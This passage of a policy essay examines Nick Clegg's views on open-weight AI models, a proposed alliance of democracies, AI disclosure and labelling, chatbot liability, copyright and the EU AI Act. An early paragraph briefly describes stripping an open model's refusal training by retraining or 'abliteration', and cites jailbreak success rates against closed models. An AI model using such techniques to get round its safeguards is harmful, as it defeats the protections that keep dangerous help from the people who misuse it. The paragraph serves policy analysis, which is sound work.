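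This is a good argument against banning open models, at least where defenders can act quickly, as they often can with software. It is much less reassuring about biological weapons, because a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. At the London event where Clegg complained of clammy hands, his colleague Joelle Pineau said that Meta would not release its speech generator because the potential for misuse was "too great". So even Meta agreed that some models should stay closed, and the disagreement is about which ones.

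Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. A chatbot refuses to help build a bomb because its developer trained it to refuse, and the effects of that training are stored in the model's weights. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model on examples of complying with harmful requests, or find and delete the internal pattern associated with refusal, a method called "abliteration". This takes little skill or money, and thousands of such versions are already on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Clegg's assurance about Llama 2 could apply only to the version that Meta released.

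The best reply is that closed models' safeguards can also be bypassed. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, estimates that sophisticated attackers succeed around half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7 per cent of the time. But a company that runs a closed model can notice the failures and close the account, whereas nobody is monitoring an open model on a private computer. The 2026 edition found misuse harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute.

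The 2025 update also put open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. On that evidence, keeping the best models closed gives defenders some months to prepare but no permanent protection. The evidence also suggests that a new open model adds little danger if equally capable ones can already be downloaded. Releasing a model openly is a much more serious decision for a company if the model is more capable than any of those.

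Meta also had a commercial interest in openness. It earns most of its money from advertising, so it lost little by giving away what OpenAI was selling. GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* explains that openness also distinguished Meta from its rivals and helped it recruit academics, who are used to publishing their work. This commercial interest doesn't make Clegg's arguments wrong, since doctors could benefit from Meditron whatever Meta's motives were, but it was a reason to doubt that Meta would keep releasing its best models.

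### After Llama

Llama 4 disappointed people when it came out in April 2025. Bosworth told Kantrowitz that Meta had used up its ideas for future models on Llama 3 and "unwittingly killed the pipeline", which left Llama 4 behind its rivals on reasoning and other techniques. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". When Meta launched its next leading model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, it kept the weights private. Bosworth says Meta wants its own model so that it can control its destiny and bargain with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models it also rents. Meta can do both without sharing the weights, but it still signed the July letter.

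Clegg's remark that the leading open models are all Chinese remains roughly true, although there are now more alternatives. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent. The Rundown AI also reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was ahead on two coding tests. The Paris company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (October 2026). Parameter count is a poor guide to a model's quality, but a ministry worried about Chinese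 bias could now choose a European model, though it would probably give up some performance.

Washington also disputes how China caught up. The July letter appeared as the White House accused China of stealing from Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'*. The signatories defend distillation, training one model on another's outputs, as a normal technique and want narrower laws against unlawful copying. If Chinese developers do rely on the outputs of closed American models, a country that adopts Chinese models to escape its dependence on America will still partly depend on it.

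## What Clegg wants governments to regulate

Most of Clegg's proposals in *How to Save the Internet* require governments to agree with one another, unlike running an open model, which a country can do alone on its own servers. His main proposal is a digital democracies alliance. He already had the idea when he was Meta's president of global affairs and wrote an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. In it, he urged the world's "techno-democracies" to work together against the authoritarian version of the internet, in which a state cuts its citizens off from the global network and watches what they do.

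### The digital democracies alliance

The alliance would begin with a treaty, which Nick Stringer, a technology policy adviser, summarises in New Digital Age's *Do you agree with Nick Clegg's plan to 'Save the Internet'?* The signatories would promise to let data flow freely between them, based on Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. They would also set standards for using AI responsibly, cooperate on security and invest in data centres. Clegg would start with the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, India and South Korea, and bypass the United Nations. His model is Bretton Woods, the 1944 conference that designed the postwar monetary system.

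In his interviews Clegg usually names only the United States, India and Europe as members, in descending order of importance. Inskeep was surprised that he ranked India above a whole continent. Clegg does so because he fears India will wall off its internet, which nobody expects of Europe. Audioboom's notes on his Washington interview call this India's "swing vote".

This is a good reason to court India, but it doesn't show which rules India would accept. Clegg says India nearly passed a law to keep all platform data inside the country. It is therefore one of the members least likely to sign a treaty on open data, even though he needs it most. It might sign in return for something valuable, such as access to American AI.

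### What countries would agree and what each would decide

Clegg told Inskeep that the alliance should keep data flows open, make AI companies show how they assemble their models, and share science on how to build AI infrastructure sustainably. He told Thought Economics that countries should agree on data flows, because once one of them insists on keeping its data at home, the others will want the same. But he said each country should make its own rules on content.

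He gave examples from his years at Meta. Scandinavian ministers used to berate him because Facebook's nudity rules stopped Swedes from posting pictures of topless sunbathing. Indian officials worried about violence between communities, and Americans tolerated violent content that Europeans did not. Platforms would rather apply one set of rules everywhere, but Clegg said they exist to serve society.

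The division is sensible for social media, but Clegg doesn't keep to it. Earlier in the same interview, he included content moderation among the things the democracies should agree on. He may have meant that they should agree on procedures, such as a right of appeal, and let each country decide what to ban. Even then, a treaty based on freedom of expression would need to set out what happens when a member bans too much.

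AI makes the line harder to draw. Suppose India ordered a company to stop its chatbot from discussing the status of Kashmir. The company could filter answers only for users in India. But if India required the company to train the model differently, the change would affect users in every country, unless the company built a separate model for India. India's content rule would then govern training, and Clegg wants the alliance to settle the rules on training.

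### The argument from rivalry with China

Clegg addresses this argument to Americans who think their country can win the AI race and then dominate. He told Albergotti that British industrialists in the age of steam may also have expected the world to revolve around them forever. He expects other countries to build their own AI or turn to China if Washington hoards its technology, so he wants the United States to share it with friendly countries while they still want it. He writes that the United States has "only a small and closing window of opportunity".

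Clegg thinks the Trump administration is making matters worse. He told Inskeep that its "mishandling" of Narendra Modi was pushing India towards Xi Jinping. He also criticised cuts to university research and stricter immigration rules, because American universities attract the world's best researchers and supply them to the country's technology companies.

The prediction has held up fairly well, since China has been offering free models to developing countries. But it is an argument for sharing technology, which Washington could do by selling chips and access to models under ordinary contracts, without a treaty that sets common rules on transparency. Clegg still has to explain why Americans should accept limits on their own companies, and people more often cite rivalry with China as a reason to refuse them.

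### Disclosure, memory and labels

Clegg also wants measures that a government could pass alone. The disclosure law he described to Thought Economics would cover both how models are trained and how they produce answers, so that people can "lift the bonnet". He admits that the disclosures may interest only specialists. They would still matter to everyone else, because specialists could look for pirated books or skewed sources in the training data.

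Second, Clegg wants simple controls over AI agents, which "know so much about us". He thinks users should be able to wipe an agent's memory or switch it off, and he fears that companies will bury these controls in the fine print. An agent's memory is usually a store of notes about the user, and software adds the relevant ones to the model's input. A company can easily delete those notes. If it also trained the model on the user's conversations, removing what the model learned is much harder, because no single part of the model holds that information. A law on wiping memory would have to cover both the notes and the training, or users could wrongly believe they had deleted everything.

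European law now requires something close to the universal labelling of AI content that Clegg said was "not going to happen". Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form and provide a way to detect it (TLT, 2026). The Act's transparency and enforcement provisions took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. The European Commission has published a code of practice on how to comply (Osborne Clarke, *Regulatory Outlook*).

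Clegg's objection about the quantity of AI content seems weak, because a program can mark every image as it generates it. A better objection is that people can remove the marks or use an open model that adds none, so an unmarked picture could still be fake. Labelling authentic material instead, as Clegg prefers, avoids this problem. A camera can attach a cryptographic signature to each photograph, which lets anyone check that nobody has altered the file. But the signature cannot show whether the scene was staged, and an honest witness's photographs from an old phone would have no signature. Using both kinds of label would work better than using either alone.

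### Liability for chatbots

Under Section 230, a platform may not be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Meta. If a chatbot's output libels the neighbour, the words came from the company's own model rather than another user, so Section 230 may not protect the company. Clegg told Albergotti that Silicon Valley had not "remotely got their head around" the day when a court tells Sam Altman or Mark Zuckerberg that "it's your AI entity".

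The companies could reply that the user's prompt and other people's writing supplied the content. This argument is more plausible for a chatbot that quotes a web page than for one that invents an accusation. Even without the shield, a company could still win the case, since the neighbour would have to prove the libel.

Clegg presented this as a warning to the industry and did not ask Congress to change anything. It may still be the strongest form of regulation he discusses, because a company that can be sued for what its chatbot tells people has a reason to test the chatbot even if no regulator requires it to.

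### Why he would not break up the companies

Clegg told the BBC's *Radical* that breaking up the big technology companies would not solve the problem of their dominance, and called for more regulation and user control. In a passage of the book quoted by The Liberati's *Tech and the future part one* (February 2026), he argues against breakups on the grounds that platforms are marketplaces. Antitrust law exists to stop dominant firms from raising prices and lowering quality, but a bigger marketplace attracts more sellers, which he says lowers prices and improves the service.

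The Liberati replies that Clegg leaves out switching costs. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, even if it gets worse, and Uber charged low prices until it had driven other taxi firms out. The essay prefers a remedy from the writer Cory Doctorow, a legal right to move to another network without losing your contacts. This is a good answer for social media. It would also improve Clegg's plan for AI agents, because users could take an agent's memory to a competitor instead of only being able to wipe it and start again.

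Clegg's case against breakups is stronger for AI than for Facebook. A few companies dominate AI largely because training a leading model costs so much, and splitting Meta into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp would not lower that cost. His position is still awkward. New Digital Age reports that he tells Big Tech to "open up, let in the sunlight or be broken up", but his belief that a breakup would not work weakens the threat.

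### Copyright

Clegg made his most unpopular remark about regulation in late May 2025, before the book was out, while promoting it at the Charleston Festival, an arts festival in East Sussex. He was discussing whether AI companies should need artists' permission to train on their work. Lucy Bannerman reported his answer in The Times under the headline "Nick Clegg: Artists' Demands Over Copyright are Unworkable", as quoted in ArnoldIT's *Hey, Creatives, You Are Marginalized. Embrace It* (2025).

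Clegg thought it "not unreasonable" that artists should be able to opt out. But he couldn't see how companies would manage "asking everyone first", and said the idea "collides with the physics of the technology itself", according to The Decoder's *Nick Clegg says a mandatory AI training opt-in would kill the UK's…* He added that such a rule would "basically kill the AI industry in this country overnight". Music In Africa's *Nick Clegg warns copyright permission laws could cripple AI industry* includes a condition that The Decoder omits, which is that this would happen if Britain did it "and no one else did".

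Training a model on licensed work is physically possible. The obstacle is the cost of finding and paying the owners, which varies a great deal. A handful of companies own most commercially successful recordings, so an AI developer can ask them for permission, but it could hardly write to everyone who has ever posted on a web forum.

More than 400 artists, including Paul McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa, had made their case in a letter to the prime minister that month, before Clegg spoke. The film director and peer Beeban Kidron organised it. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the music industry also argued that a market in licences for AI training was just emerging, and that companies would have less reason to negotiate if the law let them take the work for nothing. Meta says no workable market exists for the quantity of data it needs. Both could be right, since a market may work for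 songs but not for any other material.

Parliament was then debating a more modest demand. The House of Lords had voted on 12 May for more protection for artists, as Fortune's *British government under fire from hundreds of artists* (2025) reported, but the Commons struck out an amendment that would have made companies tell copyright owners when they used their work. Futurism thought the Commons had sided with Clegg. In effect it had, but his own position depends on something like that amendment, because artists can't sensibly opt out if they don't know which companies are using their work. Five months later, Clegg was calling for the law to force disclosure about training.

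The Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025 without the amendment, and required the government only to report on the subject. That same month Getty Images, which was suing the British company Stability AI, dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. This supports Clegg's worry about a country acting alone, because a developer can train its model in another country. In America, a judge in San Francisco ruled for Meta against authors who had sued it, but said they had made the wrong arguments and that such training would often be illegal.

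Clegg did not mention copyright when he told Inskeep and Thought Economics what the alliance of democracies should settle. Yet a shared rule is the obvious remedy if Britain cannot act alone.

### The EU AI Act and the Amsterdam talk

Clegg said that laboratories could not keep marking their own homework in a talk at the HumanX conference in Amsterdam on 24 September 2026, during a session called "Europe, Sovereignty, and the AI Race". He based his call for baseline standards on public anger, describing an "almost pitchfork rebellion" against AI, Constantin reports.

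Clegg has become more willing to regulate, though more gradually than the headlines suggest. In 2023 he warned against premature regulation, as Hogg reported. In 2024 he told a conference of the privacy association IAPP that he was encouraged to see regulators responding faster than they had to social media, but feared that countries would adopt conflicting rules. In 2025 he wanted compulsory disclosure and user controls. His impatience and his demand for testing and accountability are new.

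Clegg still doesn't base his case on the danger of the technology, which may explain why he said common standards don't have to include testing before release. A regulator could instead inspect models already in use, or make companies report accidents. These measures would be adequate for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but they would come too late for a model that helps someone make a weapon, particularly if people have already downloaded the model.

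Clegg's opinion of the EU AI Act has not changed. In Amsterdam he called it a "dog's dinner", because the European Commission proposed it before ChatGPT existed and lawmakers then added generative AI to a bill designed for something else. He compared this to building a plane in flight. The Irish Times (2024) reported that, while at Meta, he had told an audience in Ireland that officials had to "retrofit" the law and that Europe risked becoming a "museum continent".

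Clegg has the history right. The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their use, with strict rules for uses such as screening job applicants. A model like ChatGPT has no single use, so lawmakers wrote a separate set of duties for general-purpose models. Dragoș Tudorache, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, told the IAPP conference that it had come at the right time and would give industry a sense of direction. Others share some of Clegg's frustration. In June 2026 the Parliament adopted amendments meant to simplify the Act, but Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls them "more cosmetic than real" and says they mostly buy time.

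Clegg doesn't acknowledge that the late additions include something he wants, a requirement that makers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content. The Act may be badly put together, but it is closer to his own transparency proposal than anything Washington has passed.

His complaint about enforcement is more persuasive. The EU has 27 national data protection authorities, Germany has 17 of its own, and all of them apply a privacy law written before generative AI. A start-up that wants to sell across Europe may have to satisfy several of them.

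### Companies, Washington and dangerous models

Clegg warns in the book that if technology companies do not become more open voluntarily, "the choice will be taken out of their hands". Jonathan Haidt asked "By whom?" in a review for the Guardian, which the Taipei Times (2025) reprinted. Haidt and Clegg are in a dispute, with Clegg accusing Haidt of cherry-picking research, but the question is fair. Barrett adds that Meta helped fund American Edge, a lobbying campaign against regulation, while Clegg worked there, and asks why companies that fought much weaker rules would accept the alliance's rules.

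A government can make disclosure a condition of doing business in its market, as the EU has. The companies also have less to fear from Clegg's plan than Barrett implies. It would not break them up or make them ask artists' permission, and the Liberati points out that Meta already did much of what he recommends on transparency. The headline on Hannah Murphy's Financial Times review described his ideas as "big but not radical", which seems about right.

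The harder problem is the United States, which Clegg wants to lead the alliance, partly so that American companies "remain the pre-eminent global platforms". The Liberati calls the idea of Trump leading such a treaty "laughable", because he has abandoned so many international agreements. His administration prefers to deal with one country at a time, which suits a powerful country because each partner has to bargain alone. It did this in the technology agreement it signed with Britain in September 2025, which Clegg dismissed as "sloppy seconds from Silicon Valley".

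A year after Barrett's review, some of the companies were no longer the main obstacle. In September 2026 Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies were pleading for regulation, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that in the same month Trump attacked the executives who were calling for it. Clegg conceded to Thought Economics that he was describing an ideal world "which doesn't exist". The other democracies could start without America, and their combined market would give them some influence over American companies. But they would lack the country that Clegg ranks first and whose AI they most want to share.

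The alliance would also do little about dangerous models. Its members would share research and cooperate on security, but Clegg describes no way for them to stop a company from releasing a model, and China would be outside. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that guardrails against losing control of AI need both Washington and Beijing, and that Britain should use its G20 presidency to pursue them. Clegg might answer that he thinks such fears are exaggerated and that he designed the alliance for other purposes, a reasonable answer for data flows. But he told Thought Economics that countries had cooperated this way before, on trade and arms reduction, and the major arms reduction treaties were between rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, while his alliance would leave China out.
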